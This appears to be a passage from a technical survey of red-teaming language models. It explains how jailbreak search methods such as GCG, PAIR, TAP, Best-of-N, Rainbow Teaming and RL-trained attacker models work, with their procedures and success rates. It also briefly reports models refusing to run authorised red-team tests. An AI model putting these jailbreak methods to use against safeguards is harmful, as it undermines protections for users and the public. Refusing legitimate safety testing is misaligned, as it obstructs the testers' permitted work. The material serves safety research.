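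The contractors' instructions were part of the problem. The researchers had told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, which encouraged them to make the injury subtle. In a typical example, a remark about the day before only implies that somebody's throat was slit. As a result, the training data contained few blatant injuries of the kind that later fooled the classifier.

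The classifier also learned little from the adversarial examples in its training data. When the team raised the threshold to 0.5, it passed more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites, although labellers had found injuries in about two-thirds of them. According to Ziegler, the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of an attack, such as unusual wording, without getting better at recognising injuries. The results are consistent with this, since attacks took longer but misses on ordinary text did not fall. The final classifier caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier versions, but those rewrites came from the same tool, so they might have shared the same signs.

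The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, which let contractors reuse tricks that worked. Surge AI, a firm that supplied contractors, describes two of these tricks. One was to say that a character had to do something to avoid being hurt, then say that she hadn't done it. The other was to describe bleeding in poetic language. Ziegler thought frequent retraining would have stopped each trick from working and pushed contractors towards attacks that looked like ordinary text.

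He also wanted a different task, because a classifier can miss an injury when it doesn't understand the sentence. A larger model would fix that without showing whether training can prevent a capable system from causing harm. Because of these flaws, the team did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. The project does show that attacks can become slower without any measurable gain on ordinary inputs.

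### Earlier work with crowdworkers

Redwood's loop closely resembled one Facebook researchers had used three years earlier. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. Each worker could score up to five points, with two tries at each point. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the successful messages and repeated the process. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

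For comparison, Dinan and colleagues asked workers for offensive messages without giving them a classifier to fool. About 18% of those messages contained profanity, compared with under 3% in every adversarial round. In the first round, the adversarial messages relied more on negation, figurative language and knowledge of the world. A classifier trained on the ordinary messages did badly on the adversarial ones, with an F1 score of 42%, while one trained on the same number of adversarial messages reached 68%. (F1 combines the share of offensive messages that a classifier catches with the share of its accusations that are correct.)

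The improvement was narrow. When workers could reply within a conversation, their average score against the best classifier rose again to 2.89. One worker told a person who loved reading that reading the menu doesn't count, which is an insult only in context. On ordinary comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the share of flags that were correct fell from 85% for the original classifier to 71% after three rounds.

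Anthropic applied crowdworker red teaming to whole assistants. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. At each turn, a worker saw two answers from the assistant and chose the more harmful one. The researchers trained a reward model for harmlessness on these choices.

Ganguli and colleagues report that models trained with feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. This finding should be treated with caution because it relies on harmlessness scores, which the models had been trained to raise. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size.

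The attacks were also less varied than their number suggested. About 50 people wrote some 80% of them, and because workers were paid for each set of conversations, some filled in the same template repeatedly. The collection contained no requests for harmful code, although the models had been trained on code. It also lacked a kind of role-play attack that Anthropic's staff had found informally.

### Measuring robustness in hours

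Researchers still measure the time it takes to find a failure, but the failure is now usually a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of harmful requests. This is more serious than a single bad snippet because an attacker can reuse it. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, compares two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer model, but they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

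A single jailbreak time for a model can mislead because the time depends on the type of request. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that the institute later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

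The time also depends on the attacker's skill and tools. Redwood found that one of its own researchers produced worse failures than the contractors did. Converting effort to money makes different attacks easier to compare. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models, and the estimates differ more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This lower bound covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a better attack could cost less.

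### What people still contribute

People are good at noticing kinds of failure that nobody told them to look for, as Anthropic's staff did with role play, and at judging whether an output is harmful in context. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red teamers. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. One said that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking.

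Those interviews record opinions about tools that have since improved, and other evidence favours automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that on one platform of hacking challenges, users who automated their attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Only 3 to 5% of users automated anything, and they may well have been more skilled already. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that humans and software are hard to compare fairly, because human attackers range from beginners to experts and software often makes orders of magnitude more attempts. GPT-Red has outdone human red teamers at prompt injection, so people no longer have a general advantage in finding attacks.

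Human attackers now work with software tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how Davies's team, after a chatbot refused a request, used its own software to send thousands of prompts until one worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* shows that the company still tests its newest model on difficult requests from human red teamers.

Redwood had also tried to replace its human attackers with a language model. The researchers had no automatic way to check whether a snippet described an injury, so they rewarded the model for snippets on which two differently trained classifiers disagreed. The model often found harmless snippets that one classifier wrongly flagged, and its attacks lacked variety.

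## Automated search for inputs that cause failures

Any automated search needs a way to score each attempt without asking a person and a way to choose the next attempt. Redwood had trouble with both when it tried to automate its attackers. Researchers have since built many searches, which differ mainly in how they score and choose attempts. Some train an attacker model with rewards, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, but many need no such training.

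Most of the original experiments attacked models from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced. The reported success rates are therefore more useful for comparing search methods on the same target than for judging current models.

### Gradient-guided token search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). An attacker cannot simply follow a gradient through text, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist changes, then tests some of them directly. Redwood's rewriting tool also combined gradients with direct tests, but a person made the final choice.

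The search starts with a harmful request followed by a suffix of about 20 arbitrary tokens. It leaves the request alone and changes only the suffix. Its aim is to make the target model likely to begin with a particular opening, a sentence that agrees to help and repeats the request. The loss L is low when that opening is probable:

L = −log p(opening | request + suffix)

The opening has to repeat the request because a suffix could otherwise make the model say "sure" by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. The search can ignore the rest of the answer because safety alignment mostly affects the first few tokens, a weakness that Qi and colleagues later described as shallow safety alignment.

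One iteration has four steps:

1. The program computes the gradient of L at each position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much L would fall if that token stood there.
2. It shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps for 20 positions.
3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random, runs the target model on each altered prompt and computes the true loss.
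4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 iterations of 512 queries each, so finding a single suffix took 256,000 queries. The suffix usually makes no sense to a reader.

Testing swaps at every position made GCG more effective than AutoPrompt, an earlier method that chose one position in advance and tested swaps only there. With the same number of tests, AutoPrompt got Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to produce an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, while GCG did so in 88%. When any answer that attempted the harmful task counted, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 requests to Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

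GCG needs white-box access, but its suffixes can work on models whose weights the attacker has never seen. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on several open models at once and tested them on commercial ones. At least one suffix worked for 87% of requests on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. They suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of optimisation and then declined, although the loss on the open models kept falling. This suggests that the suffix had begun to overfit to the open models.

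The strange text that GCG produces is also easy to detect. A perplexity filter blocks inputs to which a language model assigns very low probability, and in one test this cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 56% to 3%.

### Attacker models that revise a prompt

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) proposed having a second language model write the attacks in ordinary prose. The method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), needs only black-box access. It starts with a harmful request and instructions that tell the attacker model to disguise the request as role play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority.

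In each iteration, the attacker model writes a short assessment of the last attempt and then a new prompt. The target answers the prompt in a fresh conversation, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the program adds the prompt, the answer and the verdict to the attacker's conversation and asks for another attempt. The attacker's weights stay the same, so it can adapt only through what is in its conversation.

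Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for each request, with at most three attempts in each, so a request used up to 90 queries. With the open model Mixtral as the attacker, they found jailbreaks for 88% of 100 requests on Vicuna-13B and 48% on GPT-4. Successful searches on Vicuna took 10 queries on average. A search took about 34 seconds and cost less than three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

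Many short conversations worked better than a few long ones. Successes were most common on the first or second attempt, and the attacker model got stuck repeating itself in conversations of more than 50 attempts. PAIR therefore seems to succeed more by starting over many times than by learning from refusals. The choice of disguise also made a large difference, since role play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna.

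A more capable attacker model does not always succeed more often. With GPT-3.5 as the attacker, the success rate on Vicuna fell to 69%, and Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered. PAIR also did badly against the most heavily safety-trained targets, with success rates of 4% on Llama-2 and 0% on Claude 2. But the perplexity filter only reduced its success rate on Vicuna from 88% to 81%.

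*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) presents Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method that is more selective about which prompts it sends to the target. The attacker model writes four revisions of each prompt instead of one. An evaluator model then discards any that no longer ask for what the original request asked for. If the request was how to cut down a stop sign, for instance, it would discard a question about repairing a fallen one. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. The search ends if an answer scores 10. Otherwise the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and starts another round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

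On 50 harmful requests, TAP jailbroke GPT-4 for 90% with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 39.6. Mehrotra and colleagues then attacked GPT-4 Turbo with parts of TAP removed to find out what each part contributed.

| Version of the search | Requests jailbroken | Average queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| No check for off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
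| One revision per prompt, search repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

Removing the off-topic check lowers the success rate because off-topic prompts can then take up all ten places at the end of a round and push out the useful ones.

These averages count only queries to the target, not calls to the attacker and evaluator models. GPT-4 was also both the evaluator during the search and the judge of the results, so a prompt could score well merely by fooling GPT-4. The researchers checked for this by reading the answers themselves without knowing which method had produced them, and found a similar pattern.

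TAP was no better than PAIR at getting past Llama-2's safety training, succeeding on 4% of the requests. GCG had earlier reached 54% on the same requests, so access to the weights appears to have made a large difference. However, Chao and colleagues measured only 2% for GCG on the same model, using different requests and a different judge.

### Repeated random variation

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that takes a harmful request and randomly scrambles some letters, changes the capitalisation and alters a few characters, leaving the text readable. The program sends the result to the target model and has a classifier check the answer. It repeats this with new random changes until the classifier flags an answer as harmful or the program has made N attempts. The method requires only black-box access. It has no attacker model and does not use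 failed attempts to guide later ones. The same approach works on spoken requests, where the program varies properties such as speed and pitch, and on images of text.

Hughes and colleagues tested random variations of 159 HarmBench requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered, with 41% within 100 variations, and with 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% within 100, at a cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000. The researchers reviewed the answers flagged by a classifier by hand, because even a fairly accurate classifier will make some mistakes over so many attempts.

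Repeated attempts explain part of the success. If a model complies with a request once in 1,000 times on average, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The random changes also help, producing 22 times as many successes on GPT-4o within 500 attempts as resending the unaltered request.

Prompts that had worked once succeeded only 15% to 46% of the time when sent again, depending on the model. The researchers also found no pattern in which changes worked for which requests. A successful prompt from this search is therefore evidence that the model does not always refuse, but it does little to explain why.

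As N grew, the attack success rate (ASR) followed a fairly regular curve,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted for each model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. This would let a developer estimate the effect of a large attack from a much smaller test. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, which makes predictions far beyond the data risky.

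*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a result for N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, through randomness in either the prompt or the target and its defences. Sending the same prompt 10,000 times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt.

The main weakness of Best-of-N is the number of queries it needs, since a provider that monitors accounts could notice thousands of garbled versions of one harmful request. An attacker can reduce this number by combining methods. Hughes and colleagues began each prompt with 100 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. This alone worked for only 6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with random variation, it reached a 74% success rate in 274 attempts, while random variation alone needed about 6,000.

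### Keeping the best attack of each kind

GCG, PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N all stop when they find one working attack. A developer who wants training data needs many different attacks, and a search that always builds on its best result tends to produce variations of the same one. Quality-diversity search avoids this by sorting attacks into the cells of a grid and keeping the best one in each. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models.

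They also used the method to find trivia questions that a model gets wrong, which is a harmless example. Suppose a small grid sorts questions by topic and opening words. The invented numbers below show how many times out of ten the target model answers each question wrongly.

| | "How many…" | "Which…" |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | How many legs does a lobster have? (3) | Which bird lays the largest egg? (0) |
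| Music | How many strings does a violin have? (0) | Empty |

The program picks a question from the grid, such as the one about lobsters, and a different cell, such as "How many" questions about music. A language model called the mutator rewrites the lobster question to fit that cell: "How many pedals does a concert harp have?" The target gets this wrong six times out of ten, so the harp question replaces the violin question in that cell.

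In the next iteration, the program picks the harp question and the empty cell. The mutator writes "Which orchestral instrument has seven pedals?" The target gets it wrong twice, and the question goes into the cell because there is no existing question to beat. In a third iteration, the lobster question becomes "Which has more legs, a lobster or a spider?" The target gets this wrong only once, but that is enough to replace the question about eggs.

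| | "How many…" | "Which…" |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | How many legs does a lobster have? (3) | Which has more legs, a lobster or a spider? (1) |
| Music | How many pedals does a concert harp have? (6) | Which orchestral instrument has seven pedals? (2) |

Because questions compete only within their own cell, the grid keeps four questions, whereas a search for the single hardest would have kept only the one about harp pedals. The grid also lets the search reuse a good idea from one cell in another, as when a question about counting body parts led to one about counting the parts of an instrument. When Samvelyan and colleagues made the mutator write each trivia question from scratch, the search filled fewer cells and found less effective questions.

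*RainbowPlus* (2025) describes MAP-Elites, the older algorithm on which Rainbow Teaming is based. MAP-Elites changes a solution first and then assigns the result to a cell. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first, so it doesn't need a classifier to sort the prompts and can direct more attempts to cells that have only weak attacks.

For jailbreaks, the grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. A judge model compared the target's answers to the new and old prompts and chose the less safe answer, instead of scoring each one, because scores would stop being useful once several prompts had reached the maximum. After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the prompts in the grid as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B.

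Prompts in different cells can still be similar, because one effective prompt may fit many cells with small edits. The researchers therefore rejected any new prompt that shared too much wording with the one it came from. Without this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the prompts became far more alike.

The 92% figure is also high partly because any unsafe answer counted as a success. When the researchers instead aimed the search at 100 specific harmful tasks, only eight of 1,000 prompts succeeded according to the benchmark's own classifier, and 66 according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. PAIR did even worse with the same model writing its prompts. The search is also limited to the categories that people put in the grid.

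Samvelyan and colleagues also used the prompts they found for adversarial training. They ran the search 15 times, fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on refusals to the prompts from 12 of the runs, and tested it on the prompts from the other three. The success rate of those prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. Training had made the model harder to attack, but by much less than the test on old prompts suggested.

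### Learning which known tactics to combine

A search can reuse the thousands of jailbreak tactics that people have already published. WildTeaming, a method from 2024, draws on a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. It picks a request and one or more tactics at random, and an attacker model turns them into a prompt. The resulting attacks are varied, but the method doesn't use its earlier successes to guide later attacks.

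Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, replaced the random choice with a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses one of several options, learns the reward for that option only, and uses descriptions of the options to predict which will do well next time. The method trains only a small neural network to predict which combinations will work, and the attacker model's weights do not change.

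Each trial begins with 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. The program represents each request and each tactic by ten numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. From these, the network computes an expected reward μ for each combination and a variance σ², which is large for unfamiliar kinds of combination. The program then draws a score at random from a normal distribution:

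score ~ N(μ, σ²)

The program gives the highest-scoring combination to the attacker model, which writes a prompt. The target responds, a judge decides whether the attack worked, and the program updates the network.

The random draw makes the search try unfamiliar combinations as well as promising ones. Suppose one combination has an expected reward of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has an expected reward of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The second will get the higher score about a quarter of the time. The user can scale the variance with a single setting to make the search explore more or concentrate on what has worked. The program never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so the network has to find similar ones.

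With one request and one tactic, there are about 670 million possible combinations, and the network has 2,201 parameters. Adding a second tactic raises the number of combinations to more than 8 trillion but would add only about 1,000 parameters. The network can be this small because it does not store a value for each combination. What it learns about one tactic also changes its predictions for tactics with similar meanings.

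Zymet and colleagues compared the method with WildTeaming over 10,000 trials on each of three open models, using one tactic per prompt. The table shows the share of trials that succeeded.

| Target model | WildTeaming | Bandit set to explore | Bandit set to concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

The bandit more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate only when the researchers set it to concentrate on what worked, which made its attacks somewhat less varied. On Llama-3-70B, this version's 4,500 successes used 1,052 different requests, and the attacks resembled one another more than WildTeaming's did. The exploring version had only 1,552 successes, but they covered 1,321 requests and were about as varied as WildTeaming's.

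On HarmBench, the bandit found a jailbreak for every request on Mistral-7B and for 93% of requests on Llama-3-70B. A request counted as jailbroken if any of up to 150 attempts succeeded, and the bandit had already trained for 10,000 trials on the same target. Zymet and colleagues took the lower figures for rival methods, including GCG, PAIR and TAP, from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods.

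The method needs only black-box access to the target, but a run of 10,000 trials took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time because each trial uses an attacker model, a target and a judge. It can find new combinations of the tactics that people have collected, but it has no direct way to discover a tactic missing from the collection.

### Agents that run the search

Open-source toolkits now offer TAP and many other attacks, along with hundreds of ways to transform a prompt. An agent can choose among them and set them up, so a person doesn't have to. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a 2026 case study by the security firm Dreadnode, in which one operator stated 68 goals in plain language. The agent selected three types of attack and five transformations, ran 674 attacks in about three hours, had a model score the answers, and wrote up the findings. It reported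 a success rate of 85%.

The target was Llama Scout, a mid-size open model that Meta released in April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Kimi 2.5 served as both attacker and judge, and Dreadnode made no formal comparison with expert human attackers. One of its researchers told Help Net Security that skilled people were still better at finding new kinds of attack and at long, context-dependent deception. A full assessment across all attack types would take days rather than hours.

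Safety training can also make a model refuse to run the tests. Dreadnode found that some models refused because they took the operator's goals to be harmful, so it used Kimi 2.5. An operator who receives hundreds of findings in an afternoon still has to work out which are real weaknesses and which are mistakes by the judge.

Dreadnode's agent chose among existing attacks, whereas the coding agents in *Claudini* (2026) modified the search algorithms themselves to produce new ones that outperformed earlier methods in white-box tests.

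## Training attacker models with reinforcement learning

PAIR and TAP leave the attacker model's weights unchanged, so the attacker starts from scratch on each request. Reinforcement learning updates the weights to make the attacker more likely to write attacks that a judge scores highly. This training takes a lot of computation, but the trained attacker can then write new attacks without a new search.

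### Four ways to write test questions

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared reinforcement learning with three simpler methods. The target was a chatbot DeepMind had built from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The attacker, also Gopher, wrote questions to open a conversation. A smaller classifier labeled the chatbot's replies as offensive or not.

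In the simplest method, the researchers gave the attacker the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them drew an offensive reply. In few-shot generation, the researchers added five of these questions to the prompt as examples, mostly ones that had worked. In supervised training, they fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked. They then trained this fine-tuned attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its questions drew offensive replies and penalizing it for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

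| Source of the questions | Questions that drew an offensive reply | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot generation | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Supervised training | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |
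| Paid human attackers | 11.7% | 69.1% |

With the weak penalty, the attacker kept using one weakness it had found, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With the strong penalty, the attacker did about as well as the human attackers, and its questions were nearly as varied. The human questions were more often offensive themselves (36%, compared with at most 19% for reinforcement learning), so people and software probably found somewhat different failures.

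### Why maximising the reward narrows the attacks

In its general form, the attacker's objective resembles the one for feedback training:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The attacker π writes an attack x, the target replies with y, and the judge gives the reply a score r. A penalty for diverging from the starting attacker π₀ discourages gibberish, because π₀ was trained on ordinary text.

Maximising this objective tends to cause mode collapse, in which the attacker narrows to a few kinds of attack that earn reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strategy A succeeds 60% of the time and strategy B 50%. If the attacker uses A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected reward before the penalty is

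0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p

This is highest when p = 1, so the best attacker never uses B. A developer would still want to know about B, because it works half the time. If both strategies succeeded equally often, every value of p would earn the same reward, so the attacker would gain nothing by keeping both. In practice it would probably settle on whichever it found first, because training reinforces attacks that have already worked.

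The penalty only partly prevents this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that the penalty merely opposes it and needs careful tuning. The effect of the tuning follows from a formula derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). The attacker that maximises J uses each attack with probability

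π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the attack's average score. Suppose the starting attacker uses A and B 1% of the time each and otherwise writes questions that never work.

| Penalty weight β | Uses A | Uses B | Writes questions that never work | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 96.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 62.1% | 22.8% | 15.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 59.9% |

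A heavy penalty preserves both strategies but leaves the attacker hardly using either, while a light penalty makes the attacker effective but almost eliminates B. The middle setting is a reasonable compromise here, but a real attacker has many more strategies, and the exponential turns small differences in their scores into large differences in how often they are used.

Collapse can also occur when the judge only passes or fails each output, so that all successes receive the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this in a toy language model that chose each token based only on the previous one. In runs from eight starting models, the share of valid outputs approached 100% while their variety fell towards zero.

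### Rewarding novelty

One remedy is to reward the attacker for trying something new. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added three terms to the reward. The first is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being less predictable. The other two reward novelty by comparing each new attack with every attack written earlier in training. One is based on shared phrases, and the other on similarity in meaning, measured with sentence embeddings.

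In the example above, strategy A's novelty bonus shrinks as the attacker repeats it. Once that bonus is more than 0.1 below B's, B yields a higher total reward, so training favors switching to B.

The record of past attacks matters because an attacker can be unpredictable and still repeat the same few prompts. In one experiment, the entropy bonus alone slightly increased the variety of meanings but not of phrasing. Making the attacker choose its words more randomly also produced less variety than the novelty bonuses. Hong and colleagues also tried several values of β, but none produced attacks that were both varied and effective.

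The bonuses increased the success rate as well as the variety of attacks against two open models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because the attacker explored more before settling on a strategy. The researchers then used an attacker with only 137 million parameters against Llama-2-7B-Chat and found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier labeled toxic.

That last result is doubtful, because the replies printed in the paper look silly rather than toxic. The classifier put the chance of toxicity at 51% for a reply claiming that college football is not a real activity, and at 94% for one explaining that a language model cannot become a doctor. The attacker seems to have found errors in the classifier rather than failures in Llama, at least some of the time.

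### Separate goals and repeated attempts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI assign the attacker a goal instead of letting it choose one. A language model generates thousands of goals, each with its own test of success. For a prompt injection, the goal might be to make the target urge the user to exercise daily, and a grader model checks whether the reply does so. The attacker receives one goal and a simple example attack, which makes it harder to meet every goal with the same trick.

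Even with different goals, the attacks often had the same style, such as a request for a satirical newspaper column. The researchers therefore had the attacker make several attempts at each goal. After each one, it learned whether the attack had worked and had to write a different one. The full reward is a product:

reward = success × similarity to the example × difference in style × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and the style term only to later ones. As with GPT-5's reward, high scores on some terms cannot offset a very low score on another. The reward includes brevity because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks look different by adding irrelevant text.

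To measure style, the program takes the embedding of an attack and removes the part that lies in the directions spanned by the goals' embeddings. It then compares what remains with the attacker's earlier attempts and rewards low similarity to the closest one.

The researchers trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows averages over three training runs. Variety scores are near zero when the attacks are almost identical.

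| Method | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonuses | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, repeated attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates count any reply that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, whether or not it matched the assigned goal. The single-attempt attacker succeeded only 15% of the time on the goal-specific tests, and the repeated-attempt attackers 3%. These low rates were probably caused by the reward's success term, which averaged the moderation score and the goal score. An attack that ignored its goal could still receive half the success reward, and Beutel and colleagues found that the attackers often produced such attacks.

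This did not happen with prompt injections, because the goal-specific test was the only measure of success there. The researchers trained the attackers on web pages and tested them with new goals on the output of other tools. The attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting. The repeated-attempt attackers also produced more varied attacks the longer they continued.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

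Another approach changes the attacker's training objective. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. If strategies A and B have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, it should use A about 55% of the time and B about 45%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained an attacker in this way by minimising

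loss = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

Here R(x) is the reward for attack x, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all attacks. The loss is zero when π(x) = R(x)/Z. If the attacker writes a successful attack more often than this, training makes that attack less likely, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would keep reinforcing it.

The reward combines the judge's toxicity score s with the attack's probability under the starting model:

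R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, this has the same form as the formula for π* above, with log s as the score. The ideal attacker is therefore similar to that of reinforcement learning with a penalty, and much of the difference is in the training. A GFlowNet can also learn from stored attacks and from samples drawn with more randomness than usual, which makes it less likely to lose a strategy it seldom uses.

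The choice of β still matters. Suppose prompts A and B have toxicity scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and are equally natural. The attacker uses A 55% of the time with β = 1 and 86% of the time with β = 0.1. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1 and found that the GFlowNet alone lost much of either its variety or its success.

They therefore added a second stage. They collected the first-stage attacks that scored above set thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate all of them equally. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

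When trained against Gemma-2B, a small Google chat model, an attacker using ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time by writing almost the same prompt over and over. Its prompts worked on only one of ten other models, Mistral-7B. The GFlowNet attacker succeeded against Gemma-2B 12% of the time before the second stage and 85% after it. Its prompts then worked on all ten other models, with success rates from 23% to 77%. An attacker with novelty bonuses found no successful attacks on Gemma-2B, but the developers of a rival method ran the comparison and may not have used the best settings for that attacker.

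In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) applied the two-stage method to newer models. Their attacker, Qwen3-1.7B, succeeded 8% of the time against Gemma 3 4B after supervised training and 79% after both further stages, and its attacks became slightly more varied. They did not test ordinary reinforcement learning or report the two stages separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the GFlowNet.

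### An attacker for goals it has not seen

All these attackers learned from a judge that could recognise the target failures, but a developer may want to test for a new kind of failure before anyone has built a good judge for it. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train an attacker that could work from a written description of any goal (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, 2026).

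The attacker started as Qwen3-8B, an open model with ordinary safety training. For each goal, a much larger Qwen model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and five yes-or-no questions for a judge. The attacker received the goal with one example and one disguise. Its reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for an unsuccessful one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

Most of the training goals concerned offensive content, such as insults and profanity. The unseen goals were mainly about code, including malware and programs that import nonexistent software packages. On new prompts for the training goals, the attacker with the best validation score succeeded 85% of the time, up from 34% before training. On the unseen goals, its success rate rose from 21% to 29%, and a version trained against a different target reached 38%.

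The attacker evidently learned something that carried over to new goals, but much less than the 85% suggests. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because a language model judged success on the training goals using the generated questions, while detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool, judged success on the unseen goals. These detectors mostly search for fixed patterns. Success on some unseen goals also peaked before training ended, which suggests that the attacker was overfitting to the training goals.

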